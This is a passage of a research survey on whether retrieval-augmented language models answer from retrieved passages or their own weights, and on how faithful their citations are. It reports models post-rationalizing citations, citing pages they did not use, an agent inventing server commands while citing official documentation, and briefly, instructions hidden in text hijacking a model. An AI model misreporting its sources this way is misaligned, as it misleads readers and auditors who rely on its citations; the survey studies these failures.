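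Human judges found 84 per cent of the altered passages fluent, compared with 98 per cent of the originals. A model may be less likely to follow a passage that contradicts itself or reads badly.

### How often newer models follow a false passage

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked models 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news and other subjects. They first asked each question without a document to learn what the model would answer from its weights. They also changed the answers in the documents by varying amounts. When the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o gave the document's answer 61 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 31 per cent. When only the document was right, both models gave its answer about 90 per cent of the time.

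Later models follow a lone false statement even more often. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each false document was a single confident sentence, such as one naming the wrong director. In one version, the model saw the sentence and the question together. In another, it answered the question first and saw the sentence in the next turn. A third version, used for 100 of the questions, told the model to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer, in per cent.

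| Model | Sentence and question together | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |

These models answered only 40 to 62 per cent of the questions correctly without a document, so many of the false sentences contradicted an answer that was already wrong. This seems to make little difference for the first three models. In a related test, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence for 98 per cent of the questions it had answered correctly and 98 per cent of those it had answered wrongly.

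The first column suggests that a passage usually explains a current model's answer when it is the only source and the model has not been told to doubt it. Real systems rarely meet those conditions, because their retrievers return several passages and their developers add instructions.

### What shifts the balance

Models are less likely to adopt a document's answer when they are more confident in their own. In ClashEval, each increase of 10 percentage points in the probability of a model's own answer made the model 1 to 4.5 points less likely to adopt the document's answer, depending on the subject area. Jeripity Venkata found the same pattern with well-known facts. After giving its own answer, GPT-5.5 switched to the document's false answer for 95 per cent of the most obscure subjects and 71 per cent of the most popular.

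How often a fact changes may matter more than how well known it is. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that contradicting text was least likely to change models' answers about facts that change over time or that people dispute. This is a problem for retrieval, because a replaceable memory is supposed to keep changing facts up to date. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect, but measured change by counting edits to a subject's database entry, and used questions about mostly stable facts.

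Models are less likely to repeat a claim from a retrieved passage when the claim is implausible. One ClashEval question asks for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a psychiatric drug, for agitation. The correct answer is 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. It answered 45 mg when given a document that listed the dose as 45 mg, and 20 mg again when the document listed 300 mg. An auditor who saw only the 300 mg document would not find the source of the model's answer in it.

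A plausible passage can change a model's answer even when the model is told to ignore it. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told GPT-5.2 to rely on its own knowledge and measured how often it kept its earlier answer. It kept that answer for 89.2 per cent of the questions when the passage agreed with it, 71.8 per cent when the passage made an implausible case for a different answer, and only 33.7 per cent when the case was plausible. For example, a plausible passage might attribute the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to the pull of Mars, and an implausible one might attribute them to a dance party.

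GPT-5.2 followed passages that contradicted what it had learned far more often than GPT-5.5 did in the last column of the table, but the tests differ. Sun and colleagues used real passages and questions with more than one defensible answer, so following the passage was not always a mistake. The opposite instruction, to answer only from the passage, also failed to give full control. Under it, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the passage was implausible than when it agreed with what the model had learned.

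Larger models have tended to rely more on their weights. In Longpre and colleagues' tests, the memorization ratio on questions resembling the training data rose from under 15 per cent for a T5 with 60 million parameters to at least 50 per cent for one with 11 billion. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, confirmed the tendency across 31 models but found large differences between model families. Training after pretraining lowered the share of remembered answers by 13 percentage points in the Qwen3 family but raised it by 21 points in one branch of the Ministral-3 family.

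Details that look irrelevant can have larger effects than any of these. Fouilhé and colleagues gave models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. In Qwen3-14B, the share of remembered answers differed by 95 percentage points between a question-and-answer format and a sentence that began "Of course, the capital of". In Pythia 2.8B, putting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of false answers from 29 to 93 per cent. The same kind of filler lowered that share in some other models. A passage about plant cells would look irrelevant in a retrieval log, yet it can change whether the model follows another passage.

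Developers can also train a model to follow its retrieved passages. Longpre and colleagues added passages with substituted answers to the training data and treated the substitutes as correct. On questions with familiar answers, the memorization ratio fell from 27.1 to 1.9 per cent, and accuracy on unaltered questions rose slightly. On questions with new answers, accuracy rose by 7 points. When the researchers trained with a worse retriever, whose passages often lacked the answer, the model learned to rely more on its weights.

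### Looking inside the model

Altering a retrieved passage can show whether an answer came from it, but this test requires changing the input. Several groups have therefore looked for signs inside the model that an answer is copied from the passage or comes from the model's weights.

Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024), in *From RAGs to rich parameters*, used two techniques to study how much models from the LLaMA and Phi families rely on a retrieved passage and how much on parametric memory. In causal tracing, researchers scramble the model's representation of the question's subject, then restore intermediate results one at a time to see which ones bring back the right answer. In an attention knockout, they stop the last position in the text, where the model computes the next word, from drawing on chosen earlier words. Models of this kind build the answer largely from the question's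 subject when they have no passage. Wadhwa and colleagues found that when the models had a passage, the last position drew on informative words in it instead, and the models made little use of parametric memory.

*Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024), a follow-up on more than 1,200 samples, reached a similar result but described the reduced use of parametric memory only as a potential effect. GPT-4 wrote the test passages, so they were probably cleaner than what a real retriever returns. The measurements are also averages, so they show how the model usually gets from passage to answer but may not show how it reached an unusual answer.

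Other researchers have traced copying to particular attention heads. *DySCO* (2026) describes "retrieval heads", which make up less than 5 per cent of a model's heads and attend to an earlier occurrence of the word the model is about to write. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) reports that switching off a selected set of heads severely damaged a model's ability to find information in its input but barely affected its recall of facts or its arithmetic.

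This separation holds for the model's abilities in general, but a head's role can change from one input to the next. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, switched off heads in a small model, Gemma 2B, while it answered questions about capitals. Switching off any of four heads made the model more likely to follow a single false sentence. When a coherent false paragraph replaced the sentence, switching off two of these heads made the model less likely to follow it. For one of the two, switching it off raised the probability of the false answer by 0.13 with the sentence but lowered it by 0.17 with the paragraph. An auditor therefore cannot use a fixed list of "context heads" and "memory heads" to tell where an answer came from.

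Two methods give results for individual answers. One of them, *ReDeEP* (2024), computes separate scores for the use of external context and of parametric knowledge, then combines them to detect false or unsupported statements. It detected more of these than methods that track only one of the two sources. But an answer from either source can be true or false, so detecting errors doesn't show that the scores identify sources correctly.

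Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal numbers whether the model had recalled an answer or read it in the passage. To create examples of each, they removed names the model already knew from the passage, so that it had to recall them, and left in names it didn't know, so that it had to read them. On three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the best classifiers scored about 0.95 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Without retraining, they also labelled 92 to 99 per cent of answers correctly on two other sets of questions.

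Part of that success may come from the texts, since a classifier given only the words of the passages scored about 0.65. Even a perfect classifier based on the model's internal numbers would only label each answer "passage" or "memory", without identifying which of ten passages supplied it. An outside auditor also could not run it on a commercial model whose internal numbers are private.

### Obedience against accuracy

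Suppose the travel company's guide wrongly gives Scotland's currency as the euro. An assistant that always follows the passages it retrieves will tell the traveller to bring euros, but an editor can find the error in the guide and change the answer by correcting it. An assistant that overrides the guide will correctly answer "pounds", but the guide doesn't explain that answer, and editing the guide may not change it. The same assistant might later override a correct price in the guide because it learned last year's price in training.

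Overriding retrieved text is most justified when the model's weights are reliable and the documents are not. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) describes a training method that rewards a model for keeping correct knowledge when a passage is misleading. On questions with wrong or mixed passages, it improved accuracy by an average of 23 per cent over a comparable method. But this figure covers only questions that the model could answer correctly without a passage, where overriding a wrong passage is certain to help. The weights contain little useful information about a company's own prices or this morning's news, so following the documents loses less accuracy there.

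ClashEval directly measures the trade-off. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question with and without the document, ranked each answer's confidence against other answers produced the same way, and kept the higher-ranked one. Accuracy rose from 61.5 to 75.4 per cent. The rate at which the model adopted a false document fell by about two thirds, but the rate at which it rejected a correct one quadrupled. The documents in this test were wrong far more often than in ordinary use, which makes overriding them look better than it would in a well-kept collection.

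This correction also weakens the assumption that overriding must make a system opaque. The software chooses between two complete answers, one of which the model produced without seeing the document, so it can log which it chose. When it chooses that answer, an auditor knows that the document played no part. The log doesn't show where in the training data the answer came from, but it keeps the document from being mistaken for the source. A system that combines the document with what the model learned in a single run has no such choice to log.

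Another compromise is for the model to report the disagreement and let the reader decide. Sun and colleagues gave models one passage that agreed with their own answer and one that contradicted it, and expected them to present both views. GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 out of 100 when the contradiction was plausible and 66.6 when it was implausible. Users therefore can't rely on a model to tell them about a conflict, especially a plausible one.

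### When passage and weights agree

Most retrieved passages probably do not contradict the model, and the answer then looks the same whichever source produced it.

Deleting or editing a retrieved passage only partly shows how much an answer depended on the passage and how much on what the model had learned. Suppose the assistant gives "pound" a probability of 0.85 with no document and 0.95 with the banknote page. Deleting the page lowers the probability of "pound" by only 0.10, so the page seems unimportant. But if an editor changes "pound" to "euro" on the page, the assistant answers "euro" with a probability of 0.90, which makes the page seem decisive. The assistant would have given the same answer without the page, and it would also have followed the page to a different answer, so neither result settles how much each source contributed when they agreed.

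Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, examined how a model's prior knowledge affects methods that score passages by their contribution to an answer. In their example, a passage correctly states that a command works in an older version of pandas, a programming library. If the model already knows this, removing the passage barely changes its answer, so the passage may score close to an irrelevant one. They compared four scoring methods on models before and after training on relevant texts. For Llama 3 8B, the agreement between the rankings of the same passages before and after training was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings. They also adapted the methods to label which passages the model had already learned from, but the methods could not distinguish these from new ones.

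Trinh and colleagues treat the low scores as a failure, because a supporting passage should count even if the weights already contain the same information. That is reasonable if the goal is to find evidence for checking the answer, but a low score is correct if the goal is to learn whether deleting the passage would change the answer. The score alone doesn't distinguish an irrelevant passage from one that repeats what the weights contain. Running the model without any passages helps, since a correct answer shows that the weights were sufficient, but the model may still have used the passage when it was there. Brink and colleagues' classifier doesn't resolve which source the model used when it had both, because they trained it only on cases where one was available. Some researchers try to avoid the ambiguity by training models so that the facts never enter the weights.

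A user might ask the model where its answer came from. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied how four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters produce such reports. For example, a model asked for the capital of France answers Paris whether its document names Paris or is about Canada. It then reports the document as its source in the first case and its own knowledge in the second. The researchers kept only runs with the expected answers and reports, so they did not measure how often the reports are accurate.

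A model stores intermediate results for every token it processes, and later tokens draw on them. After the model had answered, Afendulev and colleagues removed or replaced the stored results for the document, then asked the model about the source of its answer. In the main test, this never changed the model's report, so the model was not rereading the document to check whether it matched. Next, they kept the document's stored results and replaced those for the question and answer with results from a run that had a different document but an identically worded question and answer. Every report changed to match the other run.

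The model's report therefore depends on something it computed while answering, so it is more than a guess after the fact. But Afendulev and colleagues could not determine whether this trace records that the model used the document or only that a supporting document was available. In the Paris example, the model could answer from its weights in both runs. A model that recalled Paris from its weights might still name a matching document in its context as the source.

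## Citations in retrieval-augmented answers

Most people who use retrieval systems see a chatbot's answer with numbered links to pages, not a list of retrieved records. They take each number to mean that the sentence came from the linked page. A citation is therefore another report by a model on its own sources. Checking the page can't confirm this report, because the model could have written the same sentence with the same link whether it took the fact from the page or from its training.

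### How an answer gets its citations

Some systems write the answer first, then search for a passage that matches each sentence and add a link to it. The model may answer from its weights alone or read retrieved passages first, but in both cases the citations come from a separate search. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls both kinds of citation unfaithful by design, because the search doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer.

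Other systems have the model write the citations. The software numbers the retrieved passages, and instructions or training lead the model to put a passage's number after each statement that the passage supports. The model predicts these citations the same way it predicts any other text. After "The capital of Uganda is Kampala", it gives some probability to a full stop and some to an opening bracket. If it writes the bracket, it then predicts a number. This procedure doesn't check which passage, if any, influenced the word "Kampala".

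A model can also cite its own sources after it has drafted an answer. Command R+, which Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents, follows a four-step template. It predicts which passages are relevant, predicts which ones it should cite, writes the answer without citations, and then writes it again with citations.

### Correct citations and faithful ones

Wallat and colleagues give the example of a system asked for the capital of Germany. It retrieves two documents, one stating that the capital is Berlin and the other that Berlin has the best nightlife. If the model answers Berlin but cites the nightlife document, the citation is incorrect because that document doesn't support the answer.

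If a model answers a question about a country's capital and cites a document that supports the answer, the citation is correct. But it is unfaithful if the model already knew the answer and picked a document that agreed, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. The reader can't distinguish this from a case where the model took the answer from the document, because the answer and citation are the same in both.

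By their definition, a citation is faithful if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement. A document can also affect a statement without supporting it. For example, Atlas answered "Milan" because of a sentence that merely described Milan as well known in Sweden. Citing that sentence would have shown an editor where the error came from, but the citation would have counted as incorrect.

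Someone who only wants to check an answer may not care whether the citation is faithful. A cited passage can support an answer even if the model did not use it. If a model answers from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany and an independently written page says the same, the reader has two sources instead of one. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) therefore go too far in *Cited but Unused* when they argue that the reader should care about faithfulness because a passage that merely agrees with a claim cannot confirm it.

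The main danger is that a model may cite only the sources that agree with an answer it already had. Suppose eight retrieved leaflets give the maximum dose of a drug as 20 mg and two give it as 30 mg. If the model learned 30 mg in training and cites the two leaflets that agree, its citations are correct, and a reader who opens both will find the claim confirmed. The reader would check the other eight only if they suspected that the model had chosen its sources to fit its answer. Faithfulness also matters to an editor who wants to correct an answer, because editing a page the model didn't use won't change the answer.

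### Planting a phrase in another passage

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model, on Natural Questions. For each question, a word-matching search found 30 Wikipedia passages, a second retriever re-ranked them, and the model received the top five. The researchers then took a short cited phrase from the model's answer, usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage, and ran the model again. Because the phrase alone supports no claim, they treated a new citation of that passage for the phrase as a sign of post-rationalization.

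| Passage that received the phrase | Number of questions | Share in which the model then cited it |
|---|---|---|
| A random passage | 1,344 | 12% |
| A passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 702 | 57% |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 829 | 55% |

The percentages cover only runs in which the new answer repeated the same phrase, which happened 63 to 70 per cent of the time. For random passages, the model cited the altered passage in 116 of 936 such runs. The rate over all 1,344 questions would be 8.6 per cent.

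### The same test with a control

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (September 2026), Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on a much smaller model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They told it to end every sentence with exactly one citation. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, it correctly named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. They then copied four words of the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

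A raw count of such cases can mislead, because a model might have cited the altered passage anyway. Khan and Bhuyan therefore repeated each test without the planted phrase and subtracted that rate from the rate with the phrase. The effect of this control depends on which passage receives the phrase.

The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for something else. Suppose an answer cites passage 2 in its first sentence and passage 4 in its second. A researcher plants words from the first sentence in passage 4, then checks whether the new answer cites passage 4 anywhere. It probably will, because the old answer did too. By this count, the 7-billion-parameter model cited the passage in 100 per cent of cases without the planted words and in 79 to 90 per cent with them, so planting lowered the rate. Without the control, the second figure would suggest widespread post-rationalization.

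Khan and Bhuyan then counted only citations attached to the sentence they had taken the phrase from. The control rate fell to almost zero, and the effect of planting was 10.6 to 19.7 percentage points. Wallat and colleagues describe counting citations for the planted statement, so their 55 per cent figure should not have this problem, but they did not run a control to confirm it.

For passages that the model had retrieved but not cited, the control rate is zero by construction. Removing the phrase restores the original input, and because Khan and Bhuyan had the model always choose the most probable token, it repeats its original answer, which did not cite that passage for that sentence. The raw rate therefore equals the effect of planting the phrase. For passages brought in from unrelated questions, Khan and Bhuyan had to measure the control rate. Without the phrase, the models cited such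 a passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

The next table shows the results for retrieved but uncited passages, as percentages. Khan and Bhuyan tested the base model and three search agents that other researchers had trained from it by reinforcement learning, with rewards mainly for correct final answers.

| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
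| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

None of the agents was reliably better than the base model, and R-Search was significantly worse on RAGTruth. We would expect this, since the reward doesn't penalize an agent that answers correctly but cites the wrong passage. The experiment would probably have missed an improvement of less than about seven percentage points. The agents also couldn't search, and every model received the same five passages, so the experiment doesn't show how faithfully the agents cite pages they find themselves.

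### Why the two sets of figures differ

The two studies roughly agree on random passages. On Natural Questions, planting changed the citation in 10.8 per cent of Khan and Bhuyan's cases, compared with 12 per cent for Command R+. The studies differ much more on passages that were retrieved but not cited, where the figures are 14.0 and 57 per cent.

Model size is only one possible reason. Command R+ could cite several passages for one phrase, so it could cite the altered passage and still cite the original. The smaller model could cite only one passage per sentence, so it could cite the altered passage only by dropping the original. Wallat and colleagues also used passages that Command R+ had judged relevant, while Khan and Bhuyan used any retrieved passage that the answer hadn't cited.

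The studies also counted differently. Khan and Bhuyan included every case, whether or not the phrase reappeared in the new answer. If Wallat and colleagues had done the same, their 57 per cent would have been about 36 to 40 per cent. So the figures can't show that smaller or newer models cite more faithfully. Even within one study, the rate was much lower on RAGTruth, which consists of web text, than on the three question sets based on Wikipedia.

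### What a moved citation proves

The new citation in the Joker example is clearly bad, since a cartoon summary with four stray words at the end doesn't establish who played the part. But the original citation may still have been faithful. The model may have got Ledger's name from the passage about him and then chosen its citation by matching words. That passage would have supported the answer and helped cause it, which is all the definition requires. The citation would be faithful partly by luck, because the model would have cited another passage if the same words had appeared there.

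A citation that doesn't change in the planting test isn't necessarily faithful either. A model could answer every question from memory and then cite whichever passage best supports the answer. It would pass the test every time, because a stray phrase is poor support, even though all its citations would be post-rationalized.

Khan and Bhuyan mention that the model may instead be making a clumsy attempt to follow their instruction to answer only from the passages. After planting, the altered passage does contain words from the answer, so the model might cite it for that reason. They did not check by hand how often this explanation fits. Wallat and colleagues concede that their test assumes the added text doesn't change how the model produces its answer, which they could verify only by examining the model's internal states.

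The planting test therefore measures how easily matching words can cause a passage to be cited. Its results are a good reason to doubt that a citation records where an answer came from, but the rate at which citations move doesn't measure how many of the original citations were unfaithful.

### Editing the cited fact

Researchers can test whether an answer came from the retrieved passages by changing a fact in them, as in the experiments on knowledge conflicts. Abbas and colleagues took answers containing a date or other number that also appeared in the passages, replaced that number throughout the passages, and ran the model again. If the model repeated the original number, it had not taken the number from the passages. For example, after the researchers changed the Seljuk Empire's starting date from 1037 to 1866, Qwen2.5-7B still wrote that the empire began in 1037 and cited two of the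 altered passages.

The study tested six models on 417 to 498 such claims each. Within one model family, the share of claims that came from the model's own memory was 1.2 per cent at half a billion parameters and 13.3 per cent at 14 billion. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest share, 15.7 per cent. In the four larger models, 89 to 100 per cent of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same share as for claims taken from the passages. Readers therefore can't tell from the presence of a citation whether a claim came from the passages or from the model's memory.

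These rates depend heavily on how the passages are edited. In an early version of the experiment, Abbas and colleagues changed the text of each passage but not its title, so a model could still read "2016" in the title "2016 Summer Olympics". Editing the titles as well lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7 to 8.2 per cent. The rate was 4.6 per cent when they moved dates by two to five years and 16.3 per cent when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. The smaller edits give a better estimate, because a model is right to reject an absurd date.

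Even that estimate may be too low for ordinary use. Without any passages, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the right number for 220 of the 425 claims. For 191 of these, it followed the altered passage when that contradicted its own answer. But the original passage agreed with its own answer, so either could have supplied the number. For these 191 claims, 45 per cent of the total, the test doesn't settle whether the original citation was faithful.

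Abbas and colleagues also tried to detect the remembered claims with the usual automatic check, a model that classifies whether the cited text implies the statement. It did no better than chance. They attribute this to post-rationalization, in which a model answers from memory and then cites a passage that agrees. That argument is sound for correct citations, but they had removed the original number from every passage, so each remembered claim contradicted the page it cited and a competent checker should have flagged it. The result mainly shows that these checkers miss altered numbers, which is a problem for anyone who uses them to audit citations.

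### The decision to cite

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied the internal computation that makes Llama 3.1 8B write a citation. They gave the model one short document and a question, such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", and told it to cite the document only if it used it. The document contained the answer in one run and was a sentence of the same form about a different subject in the other. They then copied intermediate results from one run into the other and measured how this changed the model's preference between an opening bracket and a full stop.

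The question was identical in both runs, but swapping the model's internal numbers at the question's word "Uganda" between runs could restore or break the citation. This is probably because those numbers record whether the document also mentioned Uganda. The numbers at the answer word were not among the strongest influences, although they should have been if the decision to cite depended on how the model had found the answer.

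Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model relies heavily on matching names, and that it may choose citations and produce answers by separate processes. Their design makes the first conclusion less certain, because the irrelevant documents never mentioned the subject of the question, so matching names was enough to tell the documents apart. An irrelevant document that did mention the subject, such as one about Uganda's rivers, would be a harder test. They also did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they could not compare the two processes directly.

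### Citations in deployed assistants

Audits of commercial assistants mostly measure correctness, which requires only the answer and the cited pages. *DeepTRACE*, a 2025 audit framework for deep research systems, measures citation accuracy and citation thoroughness. Accuracy is the share of an answer's citations that support the statement beside them. Thoroughness is the share of all possible correct citations that the answer includes. In the paper's example, four of seven citations are correct, so accuracy is 57 per cent. The answer could have included ten correct citations to its listed sources, so thoroughness is 40 per cent.

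*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) covers 3,474 of the AI Overviews that Google shows for medical searches, which contained 24,060 statements. An automatic judge could assess 12,175 statements that had direct citations, and found that the cited pages supported 47.1 per cent of them. Another 4,996 factual statements had no citation. The judge makes mistakes, and an unsupported statement may still be true, since the cited page may just not mention the point. Still, the results suggest that people who look up medical information cannot assume that a linked page supports the sentence beside it.

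Agents that search for longer have the same problem. *DailyReport* (2026), a benchmark of everyday search tasks, describes the accuracy of such agents' references as particularly limited. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces individual errors through a research system in which several agents pass notes to one another. In one case, an agent invented a procedure for managing cloud servers, including the commands to run, and cited the official documentation, which contains no such commands.

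In another case, an agent took figures from several documents, but its notes cited only an OECD report that did not support them. The agent that wrote the final answer copied both the figures and the citation. Comparing the answer with the notes would not have revealed the error, because the two matched. A reader would have had to check the OECD report.

These audits reveal many incorrect citations, but they can't show how many of the correct ones are faithful. Testing that would require changing what the assistant retrieves and running it again, which outside auditors rarely have the access to do.

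### Do readers open the links?

Citations can help people check answers only if people open the cited sources. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports a user study in which people hovered over or clicked on references less than 25 per cent of the time on every platform. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22 per cent for hovering and 12 per cent for clicking. Satisfaction remained high even with systems whose references were less accurate.

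In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people a commercial chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some of which were random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Many readers therefore seem to take a link as a sign of quality without checking where it leads.

Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Checking may have exposed bad sources, but people who were already suspicious may also have been more likely to check. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because Ding and colleagues controlled which citations people saw but not whether they opened them. Either way, checking wouldn't reveal that a correct citation was post-rationalized, because the reader would find the claim on the cited page.

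### Removing passages and measuring the effect

Instead of asking a model for its sources, researchers can work out which parts of the input affected the answer. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, do this by deleting text. Their method splits the retrieved text into sentences and deletes a random half or so of them. The model then computes how probable its original answer is with the remaining text. After repeating this with different random selections, the software fits a simple formula to the results:

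log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

Here p is the probability of the original answer, and each v is 1 if its sentence was present and 0 if it was deleted. b is a starting value, and each w is the score of one sentence. The fitting procedure pushes most scores to zero because usually only a few sentences matter. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

On question-answering and summarization tasks with two small models, this method found the sentences whose removal changed the answer at least as well as attention, gradients and similarity of meaning did. When instructions that Cohen-Wang and colleagues had hidden in the text hijacked the model's response, the method ranked those instructions first more than 95 per cent of the time. An ordinary citation might never point to such a passage, because the passage need not support anything the model writes.

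A high score is direct evidence that a passage contributed. Low scores are harder to interpret, partly because several passages may contain the same fact. In the earlier example, the model gives "pound" a probability of 0.3 with no documents and 0.9 with the banknote page, the Edinburgh guide or both. When fitted to all four combinations, the formula gives each page a score of about 1.5 and predicts that deleting one of the two pages would lower the probability from 0.95 to 0.81. In fact, the probability would stay at 0.9. The scores correctly show that both pages can help, but they don't show that either page could be deleted without lowering the probability.

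A passage may also score low because the model had already learned the answer in training, the problem that Trinh and colleagues examined. When Abbas and colleagues ran ContextCite on Qwen2.5-7B with 64 deletions per claim, its scores separated claims learned in training from those taken from the passages no better than chance. Comparing the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without all the passages worked better. But Abbas and colleagues concluded that this comparison measures what the model had learned, not what it used to answer. The comparison was not accurate enough on any of their models to make flagging suspicious citations worthwhile.

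The method's main drawback is the computation it requires. It needs 32 to 256 extra runs of the model, although each run only scores an existing answer, which is faster than generating a new one. It also requires access to the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

Passages that cause an answer usually support it as well. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of citing sentences in long documents, using a score out of 100 that combines how well the cited text supports each statement with how many of the citations are relevant. Llama 3.1 8B scored 19.7 when asked to cite its own sources. It scored 68.9 when the citations were chosen by ContextCite, which measures what caused the answer, using 256 runs. That was slightly higher than GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet scored when asked to cite their sources.

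### Attribution from inside the model

Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, find citations using the model's own calculations instead of repeatedly deleting text. Their method, MIRAGE, compares the model's predictions for each word of the answer with and without the retrieved text. A word whose probabilities barely change needs no citation. For each word that depends on the text, MIRAGE identifies what the model would have written without it, then calculates how strongly each retrieved token pushes the model towards the word it wrote instead. This calculation uses gradients, which measure how much the output would respond to a tiny change in the input. MIRAGE cites the documents containing the most influential tokens.

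Qi and colleagues compared the results with human judgements on 1,144 examples in five languages. The best version agreed with people 86.7 per cent of the time, compared with 84.2 per cent for an 11-billion-parameter model that checks support, aided by machine translation. The people judged whether a document supported the answer, so their agreement shows that the citations are plausible but provides little evidence about whether those documents caused the answer.

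The argument for the method's faithfulness is that it uses the calculation that produced the answer. But a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change and may not predict the effect of deleting a whole passage. The first step also compares runs with and without documents, so it can miss a fact from the documents that the model could have produced without them.

The method requires much less computation than ContextCite. According to Abbas and colleagues, it takes two ordinary runs and one backward calculation for the gradients. But it needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial assistants.

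### Choosing the evidence before writing

Another approach reverses the order of post-rationalization. The system first selects the relevant extracts, then writes each sentence from the extracts selected for it and cites them. *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) reports that this made citations far shorter, with little loss of accuracy, and cut the time people needed to check facts by almost half.

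If the writing step receives only the selected extracts, no other passage can directly influence the wording, which is a stronger guarantee than a model's own citation provides. The extracts may still not account for the whole answer, because the writing model can add information from its training, and the selecting model may choose extracts that fit an answer it learned in training. The approach also needs several steps, and a fact missed during selection may never reach the answer.

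Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, train a model to write a plan, list the documents it will rely on, reason using only those documents and then answer, all within a single response. The training rewards it for the right format, documents and answer. A second model also checks whether the reasoning follows the plan, stays within the listed documents and leads to the answer.

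On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 35.8 to 53.1 per cent. The share of its responses that the second model judged faithful rose from 58.5 to 83.9 per cent. Part of the gain in accuracy comes from the reward for correct answers, so it doesn't measure the benefit of faithfulness alone. But Liu and colleagues found that adding the faithfulness rewards usually raised accuracy slightly and seldom lowered it.

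"Faithful" here means that the written reasoning is consistent and supported by the documents. The model still has every document in its input when it lists the ones it will use, so the list limits what it may cite but not what it can read. It could also work out the answer first and then write a plan, a list and an argument that lead to it. The structure gives an auditor more statements to check against the documents, but it doesn't show that the model used the written reasoning to reach its answer.

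### Rewarding faithfulness in training

Other training methods use "faithfulness" for different goals. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes training a research agent with a reward for citations. Another model judges whether the cited text supports a claim fully (1 point), partly (0.5) or not at all (0). The paper calls this faithfulness, but a post-rationalized citation would earn the full point if the text fully supported the claim. The reward encourages correct citations, which is valuable given the results for Google's medical summaries, but it doesn't measure whether the agent relied on the cited text to make the claim.

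Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, reward search agents for searches that follow from the reasoning before them, reasoning that uses what the search returned, and answers that follow from the reasoning. Training with these rewards improved the use of retrieved information by about 14 per cent over Search-R1, and accuracy rose too. This could make an agent's log more informative, but the researchers did not measure whether the agents' citations were faithful.

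Chuang and colleagues come closer to rewarding causes. Their system tries up to ten sets of citations for each statement. For each set, it compares the probability of the statement when the model sees only the cited sentences with the probability when it sees everything except them:

reward = log P(statement | cited sentences only) − log P(statement | all other sentences)

A set of cited sentences scores well if the statement is likely with those sentences and unlikely without them. For a model already trained to cite, choosing the best set raised the citation score from 73.8 to 77.5. After training on these choices, the model scored 77.9 on its own, without the extra computation during use. Choosing the best set again raised its score to 79.1.

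The score measures support as judged by GPT-4o, so the experiment shows that rewarding causal effect makes citations more correct, but it doesn't directly show how many became faithful. Choosing among citations leaves the wording of the answer unchanged, so it can't make the model rely more on the documents. The system also picks the best available set of citations even when no set has much effect, so a statement the model remembered from training can still receive a citation.

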